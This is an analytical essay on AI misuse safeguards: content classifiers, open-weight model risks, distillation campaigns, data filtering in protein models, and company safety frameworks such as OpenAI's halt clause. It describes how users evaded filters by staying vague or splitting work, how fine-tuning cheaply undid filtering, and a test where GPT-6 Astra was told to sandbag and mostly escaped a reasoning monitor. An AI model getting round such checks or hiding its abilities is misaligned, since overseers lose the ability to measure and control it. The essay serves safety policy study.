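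Safeguards also worsen some results for ordinary users. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computing tasks, even though the two are the same model. Anthropic attributed the gap to safeguards against hacking that had interfered with unrelated tasks. In July, many users were convinced that Fable was less intelligent than before its suspension. Outside testers found that the model had not changed, but a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

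In biology, Anthropic accepted far more false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked questions sometimes comically broad. The filter effectively withheld the subject from the public, so it only had to detect biology, not users' intent.

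On August 7, Anthropic narrowed the filter after rewriting the rules with expert advice, describing harmless uses in more detail and retraining the classifier. Fable now sends about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to a weaker model, so it can explain a laboratory result or help a doctor with clinical work. It still does not answer questions on virology, toxicology or the design of molecules.

Anthropic says the new filter still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish how much more of that research now gets through. That figure would show whether the company improved the filter or mostly loosened it.

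### What people did when the filters stopped them

The cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 show how classifiers perform outside tests, when the attacker wants the answer more than a reward. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The plan included genetic changes associated with airborne spread, and the research group probably had samples of the virus. The filters confined this work to weak models that cannot do expert-level biology, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then, after Anthropic retired it, Claude Haiku 4.5.

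Here the filters worked much as Anthropic intended. They did not end the project, but they kept a skilled scientist from getting help with it from a capable AI assistant. The researcher spent weeks trying to get help and apparently didn't find a way around the filters, although it is not clear how hard the researcher tried.

Fable's filters were less of a setback for Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu wanted to copy the hacking abilities of leading American models through distillation. It tried Fable first, but Anthropic's filters spoiled the results and Zhipu eventually gave up on it. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because they judged that both had weaker safeguards. They used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the other model's answers.

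Zhipu's decision is good evidence for the filters, since a well-funded laboratory with skilled staff concluded that Fable was not worth the effort. It is also a clear case of displacement, because Zhipu moved to another company's top model, whereas the researcher had to settle for models far below the best. Anthropic has a commercial interest in telling this story about a competitor, but the story also reflects badly on Anthropic's own older model.

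In other cases the filters let the work through. The grant application on the smallpox family of viruses, which passed because of its stated aim, concerned a state-associated laboratory that planned to use live viruses. Two further cases involved toxins. The researcher looking for painkillers in venoms built a system for designing new molecules. Another researcher redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and also worked on a protein from a haemorrhagic fever virus.

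The second toxin researcher asked Claude to help write progress reports and to keep the descriptions of the toxin and the viral proteins vague. An investigator who knew about the rest of the project would find that suspicious. A filter that processes only the report has little basis for blocking it, because researchers may also be vague to protect unpublished work or a patent.

Anthropic says its filters let most of the toxin work through by design, because they are meant to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, not to stop trained scientists from studying new compounds. The jailbreak tests therefore leave out an important route to misuse, since a scientist whose dangerous work looks like medicine doesn't need a jailbreak. Even if a filter passed every test in this section, the model could still help that scientist.

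The safeguards only partly blocked requests from the group building rockets in Yemen. The group hid what its software was for and divided the work among many sessions. Anthropic has since introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, but has not reported how well they work.

### Is vetting the only safe way to offer frontier biology?

The toxin cases are the main basis for Anthropic's view that trusted access programmes are the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities. They do support its point that a classifier often can't determine a user's intent. Better training would help a classifier interpret a request, but the request doesn't contain the missing information about intent. A filter that analysed weeks of an account's history might do better, for example by detecting that a researcher had become vague about a toxin. But it would need stored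 records and a way to connect a person's accounts, which is the kind of information Anthropic says is necessary.

The cases don't fully support the word "only". They show that filters are not enough by themselves, but not whether a trusted programme would have done better. A programme that relied on qualifications alone might have admitted these scientists, and the clearest reason to reject them would have been the country they worked in.

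A developer could also decline to offer the capability to anyone outside the company. This would be safer than vetting, because no applicant could deceive the developer, but it would give up the medical research that Anthropic considers the greatest opportunity for AI to do good. Calling vetting "the safest way to offer these capabilities to scientists" would therefore be more accurate than calling it "the only safe way".

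Anthropic has since built its products around this idea. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working in biomedical research or cybersecurity can now apply for Mythos through verification programmes, while everybody else uses Fable, which has stronger filters. The classifier now only has to detect virology, and the people who review applications decide whether a virologist is honest.

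How far a developer can rely on a classifier alone therefore depends on the subject. Instructions for making a known weapon have few harmless uses, so a developer can block them strictly without inconveniencing many people. The published tests are most encouraging for these requests. In research on viruses and toxins, a developer that relies only on a classifier must either shut out a whole profession or help some people it should not. In hacking, rules such as the one about source code reduce this problem but don't remove it.

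A blocked user still gets an answer from the weaker model, unless that model refuses too. When Fable went on sale in June, Anthropic sent blocked biology questions to Opus 4.8. By August it was sending them to Opus 5, the model that had drafted the smallpox-family application. Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable, so the filter still limits what an anonymous user can get. But that limit rises whenever Anthropic replaces the weaker model with a better one, even if nobody breaks the filter.

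## Open-weight models that no developer can withdraw

Anthropic can choose which weaker model answers a blocked request, but it cannot stop the user from downloading another model elsewhere. The "adaptation buffer" that AISI describes therefore lasts only until a downloadable model can do the same work.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer that publishes a model's trained parameters, or weights, permanently loses its access controls. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer can't fix a weakness or withdraw the model later, because people can copy the weights and run them on private computers. The model may have been trained to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily.

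ThreatDown's count on Hugging Face showed that models without refusals are easy to find. But removing refusals doesn't make a weak model more capable, so the count doesn't measure how much these models could help an attacker.

Open weights also have benefits. An organisation can run the model without sending its data to anyone, and no provider can change or retire the model it relies on. Some safety research, including AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

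Some controls remain, starting before the model is published, when the developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Companies that rent out computers can also refuse customers or watch for abuse. They have some power because the best open-weight models are large. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T, judging by its name, has 2.4 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of about 30 H100 chips. Few criminals own that many, so most would have to rent them or use a company that already hosts the model.

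A company that hosts an open-weight model can ban customers and filter requests much as Anthropic does. But several companies can host the same model, and an attacker can choose the least careful one. The US export rule of November 2026 would not apply to such an attacker, since it covers only much larger customers. Smaller models need far less hardware, so their users may not have to rent any.

The developer can also decide not to publish the weights. This keeps every other control available, but it works only if all developers with a similar model do the same, because one release is enough to make the capability available to everyone.

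### Four to seven months behind in hacking

AISI's July 2026 comparison used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. The easiest suited a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest usually required a security specialist with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second kind used simulated networks, in which the model had to plan and carry out an entire attack by itself. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model attempted it ten times.

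AISI converted the scores into months by finding a closed model with a similar score and counting the time between the two releases. On the short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. In The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

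One result doesn't fit this range. On the test network The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best closed models for hacking. DeepSeek was therefore more than seven months behind the best closed models on long attacks. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few such networks, and because it can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't manage a long plan. A human attacker could step in to help with either problem, as Vapor Panda's operators did.

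The open models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. An attacker who loses access to Claude could switch to an open model that is several months behind in capability and still save money. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the safeguards of the two open models barely hindered the tests.

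AISI warns against applying its result to anything except hacking. For abilities in general, the research group Epoch AI has found a similar gap of about four months since January 2026. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, which reports the figure, notes that it depends on a generous definition of catching up.

A gap of a few months matters more when models improve quickly. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind could complete tasks about 36 to 55 per cent as long as those a leading model could. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend in April, so the same gap in months may now mean a larger difference in ability.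 AISI said it could not predict from its comparison whether open models would repeat that jump.

### Kimi K3 and the hardest attacks

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched the next open model, Kimi K3, on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model before the planned release of the weights.

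In the joint assessment, published by CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the best American models. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in turning known software flaws into working attack code. It covers 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent, while The Decoder gives an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

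In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had succeeded in six and seven. A closed model had first completed one of AISI's networks only that spring, so an open model followed within a few months, though it was much less reliable.

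One success in ten could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. But the test network has an intentional route for the attack, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the evaluators gave the model its initial access. The result is a reason to worry about small, badly protected companies, but it is weaker evidence of a threat to well-defended ones. Open models were also still far behind in July at writing new attack code, the hardest part of the work.

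The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but an anonymous attacker doesn't get those versions. Fable 5.1, for example, passes flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8, so an open model only has to match Opus 4.8 to be as useful to someone who can't get past the filter. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, TechInformed reports. A licence may restrain businesses that could be sued, but it will do little to deter criminals. Governments have good reason to test a model before its developer releases the weights, because nobody can reverse the release, but testing reduces misuse only if the developer or a regulator acts on the results.

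The evidence on biology is thinner. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation by SaferAI, a safety organisation. The evaluation found GLM-5.2 a few months behind leading closed models on both hacking and biology tasks, and recorded no refusals. The closed models are already strong in biology. In April 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 outscored all of SecureBio's human experts on tests of biological knowledge. The results were less conclusive on tasks the model had to carry out as an agent, and neither kind of test measures whether someone could succeed in a laboratory.

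### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Specialised biological models, which developers usually publish with open weights, need a different kind of protection. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that such models can't recognise a user's intent or refuse a request. A developer can instead try to keep a dangerous ability out of the model from the start. On October 26, 2026, AISI announced two studies relevant to how well this works.

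In the first, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained versions of ESM-2, a widely used protein model that learns by predicting hidden parts of a protein's sequence. The versions had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Some learned from the full data, and others from data with viral proteins filtered out. The strictest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins, while the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

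Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting those proteins, especially the larger models, but left them about as good at predicting others. The researchers also had the models rank mutations by their effect on a protein and compared the rankings with laboratory results. As the unfiltered model grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, its rankings for viral proteins improved considerably. A model trained without viral proteins achieved only 36 per cent of that improvement, but 99 per cent of the unfiltered model's improvement for other proteins.

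Much of the effect came from one family, the retroviruses, which includes HIV. For the family that includes influenza, filtering lowered the correlation with laboratory results by only 0.018, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On this test, filtering would have done almost nothing for a developer worried about pandemic flu. ESM-2 was already relatively poor at predicting viral proteins, so there may have been little ability to remove.

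Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on chosen data, then restored nearly all the lost performance. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost between $47 and $79, not counting the work of finding the missing sequences, though most of those are public. The 3-billion-parameter model needed at least three times as much computing as the 650-million-parameter one, so the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

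The study covers one type of model, with a single training run for each version. It measures predictions about viral proteins, and nobody can yet reliably use these to estimate the risk that someone makes a dangerous virus. It is still strong evidence against relying on filtering alone, because the researchers undid the safeguard for less than the price of many textbooks.

Researchers have also tried filtering on ordinary language models, with a similar result. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found filtering far more resistant to fine-tuning than safeguards added after training. Maiwald and colleagues nevertheless calculate that someone with suitable data could reverse it in a 6.9-billion-parameter model for less than $100. *Deep Ignorance* also found that a filtered model could use the missing information if given it, for example through a search tool. Filtering is therefore most useful when the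 information is hard to get elsewhere.

This makes controlling the data more promising. When Maiwald and colleagues withheld only some viral families, the model generally did not compensate by learning from the others. If laboratories restricted access to new data on a dangerous family, developers elsewhere might be unable to restore a model's ability with that family through further training. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that excluded knowledge can generalise more broadly, which is a reason for caution.

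### Rebuilding a tool from its paper

A developer could keep a biological tool private and publish only a paper about it. AISI's second study, *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), tested whether coding agents could then rebuild the tool. It gave four agents the training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor and either the paper or only its abstract, without internet access.

They worked on selected functions of three tools. ProteinMPNN designs a protein sequence to fit a given shape, and RFdiffusion3 generates new protein structures. The third tool designs small molecules, and its developer has never released the code. The table gives each agent's average over three attempts with the full paper, as a percentage of the original tool's score.

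| Agent | ProteinMPNN | Closed molecule tool | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 109.5 | 100.7 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5 | 99.5 | 99.6 (looked up known structures) |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 92.0 | 99.2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T (open-weight) | 76.7 | 99.9 | 18.2 |

An agent could score above 100 without building a better tool, since the agents concentrated on one measure. For the closed tool, that measure was only whether the molecules were chemically valid, which all four agents managed easily. No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three tools. GPT-5.6 Sol's high score came from a lookup table of known proteins. The original training code also didn't succeed within 12 hours, so the agents may have lacked time rather than skill.

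An attempt cost between $13 and $31 on average. Keeping details out of the paper would not have hindered the agents much, because they averaged 84.5 per cent on ProteinMPNN with the abstract alone and 92.2 per cent with the full paper. Memory may explain some of this performance. ProteinMPNN's code is public, and the researchers found signs that agents recalled details of it in 17 of 24 attempts, compared with three of 24 on the closed tool.

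The researchers also tried Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, did about as well on ProteinMPNN as GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal by one company's best model therefore does little to protect a simple tool that an open model can rebuild. For a tool as complex as RFdiffusion3, keeping the code private may still work for now.

Agents could also help people undo filtering. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that agents could modify biological models as well as build them. The $79 in Maiwald and colleagues' study covers computing, but the person doing the work still has to know how to fine-tune a model. An agent that can train ProteinMPNN from scratch could probably supply much of that knowledge. But the researchers in both studies already had the right data, which is another reason to protect data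 that is not yet public.

### Distillation as a leak

If a company distils a guarded model into its own model and publishes the weights, anyone can use what the new model learned without the original developer's controls.

Anthropic attributes the following traffic to Chinese companies, all of it in 2026.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
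| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Alibaba's campaign continued after the ban on its first pool of accounts and peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that several companies bought access from the same resellers. A company can also collect answers without sending questions, as SenseTime did by buying records of other people's conversations with Claude.

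Anthropic could observe the requests, the accounts and the answers it sent back. It had to work out who was behind the accounts, and says it has high confidence in its conclusions. The effect of the answers on the other companies' models is much harder to establish. Anthropic says Alibaba used them to help train three generations of Qwen, but it has not published a comparison of Qwen trained with and without them, which would require Alibaba's cooperation.

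Anthropic's own experiments provide indirect evidence. The company found that distillation could greatly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, and that a distilled model could help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the answers it was trained on contained little about either subject. The explanation is that better general reasoning helps with almost everything. This is plausible, but Anthropic gave no figures, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

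Most of the traffic from these campaigns came too late to account for the 4-to-7-month gap that AISI measured. DeepSeek V4-Pro came out about three months before the DeepSeek traffic in the table, and GLM-5.2 came out in June, when Anthropic was only beginning to count Zhipu's traffic. Earlier campaigns, some of which Anthropic had reported in February, may have contributed, and so may the companies' own research. The summer traffic is more likely to affect models released later.

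Distillation may also produce uneven copies. The Decoder suggests this may be why Kimi K3 fell so far behind on attack code. A copy could pick up its teacher's general reasoning but miss skills that the teacher's filters keep out of its answers. Zhipu's failure to get useful hacking answers from Fable is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

If distillation does narrow the gap, bans and filters could delay the next open model as well as stop individual attackers. Anthropic now shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, which makes the answers less useful for training other models. Even a one-month delay would matter if the gap is four to seven months.

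### What defenders finished in seven months

Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how defenders can use such a delay. On April 7, 2026, the company began giving selected businesses and open-source groups access to Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. If AISI's gap holds and is counted from that date, an equally capable open model would arrive between early August and early November 2026.

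Claude Mythos found flaws much faster than people fixed them. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reported in May that Anthropic had told maintainers of open-source projects about 530 serious flaws, and that they had fixed 75. A serious flaw took about two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of these findings. The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in it by early November, 217 of them marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

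After seven months, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of the flaws they knew about, which is very low. They had fixed 217, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that they had received another 4,866. The fix rate for all 37,966 findings was lower, at 0.6 per cent, because most had not yet reached anyone who could fix them.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger also covers only open-source software, so it leaves out the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Anthropic reports that one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many fixes as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Large companies with paid security teams may therefore have used the time well, while volunteers fell behind.

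The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, shows the problem volunteers face. According to VulnCheck, the project rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities. If the other 15 were all genuine and each took two weeks to fix, fixing them one after another would take 30 weeks, or about seven months. A project can work on several flaws at once, but it also has to spend time on the reports it rejects.

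AI could speed up the fixing too, but it is less reliable at that. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write fixes for six serious flaws. The fixes rarely blocked every route of attack while leaving the software's behavior unchanged. Skilled engineers still have to check the fixes, and there are too few engineers for the number of flaws.

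Users then have to install the fix. Publishing a fix can alert attackers to the flaw, and in *AI Without Guardrails Is Driving a New Era of Cybercrime* (Alger, 2026), Shane Barney of Keeper Security says companies should expect attacks within hours, not weeks. A browser that updates itself can be safe within days, but a hospital or factory that must test every update first may remain exposed long after the seven months are over.

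The window can also be shorter for defenders than for attackers, because most defenders are not in the programme. A small software company outside it, for example, can't use Mythos to search for flaws in month 0. But the window may be longer for the most advanced skills. More than three months after Glasswing began, Kimi K3 could not produce the most serious kind of attack in ExploitBench.

Defenders can do less with a few months in biology. They can improve surveillance for new pathogens and screen the people who use biological tools, but they have no equivalent of a software update to protect the population. The first covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation, which was exceptionally fast. A delay of four to seven months would be too short to repeat that, even if defenders knew on the first day which virus to prepare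 for.

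## What company frameworks and laws require when safeguards fall short

When a filter fails or a banned user returns, the developer usually decides for itself whether to add safeguards, withdraw the model or stop training the next one. Company frameworks and laws put some limits on that choice. The leading developers have published safety frameworks that commit them to stronger protections once a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold, and some governments have passed laws that build on these frameworks.

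The frameworks address what a model could do in the worst case, so ordinary misuse rarely falls under them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The ShinyHunters data thefts fall far below that threshold. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected, but no number of banned accounts automatically triggers a halt.

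### Anthropic's withdrawn commitment to pause

Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

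Anthropic dropped this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July 8, justifies the change on the grounds that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

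Anthropic's policy now separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It sets two misuse thresholds, both for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic promises to protect such models with classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, and to test continually for jailbreaks. That is a modest minimum, because Cunningham and colleagues recorded 13 serious breaks of a system built on that first design.

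A model reaches the higher threshold if it could replace one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon with effects at least comparable to those of covid-19. Anthropic recommends that at this level even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably. But it promises only to apply protections at least as strong as those for the lower threshold to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats.

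Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, although many of the most serious misuse cases the company has published involve hacking. The company deals with harms outside the policy through its usage rules, which let it ban an account but don't oblige it to delay a model.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the company has assessed the risks adequately and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as risky, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. This check is useful because a company competing with others can almost always make that argument.

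Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Both promises apply only to models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. A model that crossed a biological threshold with inadequate filters would therefore not trigger a mandatory delay unless it had also crossed the research threshold.

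In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, and it paused some training that summer. But because this is an option rather than a promise, outsiders can't hold the company to it.

### OpenAI's halt clause and Google DeepMind's release rule

OpenAI's framework, last updated in April 2025, does include a halt. It sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, for hacking, and for AI self-improvement. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. In hacking, it is High if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

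A Critical model needs safeguards even if OpenAI never releases it, because it could be dangerous during development. In hacking, a model is Critical if it can do either of two things without human guidance:

- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal

OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The same rule applies to Critical models in biology and self-improvement.

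The halt clause is easier to satisfy than its wording suggests, because OpenAI sets the standard for ending the halt. The framework also requires safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently, without defining "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted when the document came out, objected that it specified no level of assurance for safeguards and so wasn't much of a commitment. That objection still holds, since two people could read the same test results and disagree about whether OpenAI had met the requirement.

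OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they appoint, makes the final decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but management appoints its members and can decide without it. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

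The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm the release, announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic has also allowed for competition, but by withdrawing a general promise rather than attaching conditions to one, as OpenAI did.

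The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) mainly restricts the release of models. Its misuse thresholds cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, and harmful manipulation. Once a model reaches a threshold, the company must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must approve it before general release. Without that approval, the company cannot release the model generally, but it does not necessarily have to stop training. The first version, from 2024, listed pausing development as a possible response if a model neared a threshold before protections were ready.

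### From a Critical warning to release in four weeks

OpenAI's halt clause had its first real test in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, which OpenAI published on August 7, announced that the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had Critical hacking capabilities. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It had also paused some training after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, an incident that did not involve Astra.

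Under the new controls, OpenAI encrypted the model's weights, isolated the computers on which it ran code, and monitored every use of Astra with tools. If the monitoring system detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

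On August 28 the company restarted the large training run it had held back longest. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. GPT-6 Astra went on sale on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning.

The rating is based mainly on tests that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes. The model got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into attack code, but it may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore also had the model look for unknown flaws in real software, while experts supervised but gave no advice.

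Astra needed 29 hours to break into a browser. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours. In tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

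Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on what counts as specifying safeguards. The 2025 framework lists required security controls only for High models, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached Critical. In August it was still rewriting the document. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the document dated to 2023. If the August controls count as a Critical standard, OpenAI halted the work that fell short of it and resumed once the work complied. If the rule calls for a general standard that outsiders could apply to the next model, OpenAI continued smaller-scale training without one.

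The halt was partial on either reading. OpenAI still lost time and computing to it, so the framework, together with the Hugging Face break-in, seems to have changed what the company did. The framework did not give anyone outside OpenAI a way to check when the halt should end.

The case for releasing Astra depended on containing its abilities. In OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers added further protection, and OpenAI at first limited the most advanced hacking work to a small group of testers. Astra still complied with the other 8.5 per cent of test requests, so containment depends heavily on the classifiers and on quick bans.

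### What the UK test adds

On December 1, 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took it over without help in every run they completed and did original security research along the way. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra, the version released in November, was $168.

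AISI believes the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating of both models. This evidence is valuable because it comes from outside the company and involves a hardened target, a kind Irregular had not seen Astra defeat. But nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off, so the test measures the models' capabilities rather than what a customer can get them to do. The $168 cost would deter very few criminals who got past the safeguards.

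### Thresholds that are hard to measure

OpenAI's framework can stop training only if the company recognises that a model is Critical. OpenAI used four tests of whether Astra could help experts develop new biological threats, and the model scored below the warning level in all of them. It came closest when predicting how well variants of a virus used in gene therapy would package their genetic material, scoring 0.528 against a warning level of 0.600. OpenAI calls its warning levels preliminary and based them partly on expert opinion. Different experts might have set them higher or lower, which could affect whether development is allowed to continue.

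A model could also hide its ability. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge without being caught. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the result is evidence that it can do this, not that it tends to. But OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably, which is a problem for a safety framework that relies on test scores.

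OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposes a rule that depends less on thresholds. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. They would have to argue in writing that the run is safe even if no test had shown danger. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, though, and was still working on the framework to codify them.

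OpenAI also wants its competitors to face similar rules. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a proposal that all developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of agreed limits. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it left the exact limit open.

### Staff who doubt that their models can be released

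Axios reported on November 24, 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. These models are far more powerful than the companies' public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others say training should stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

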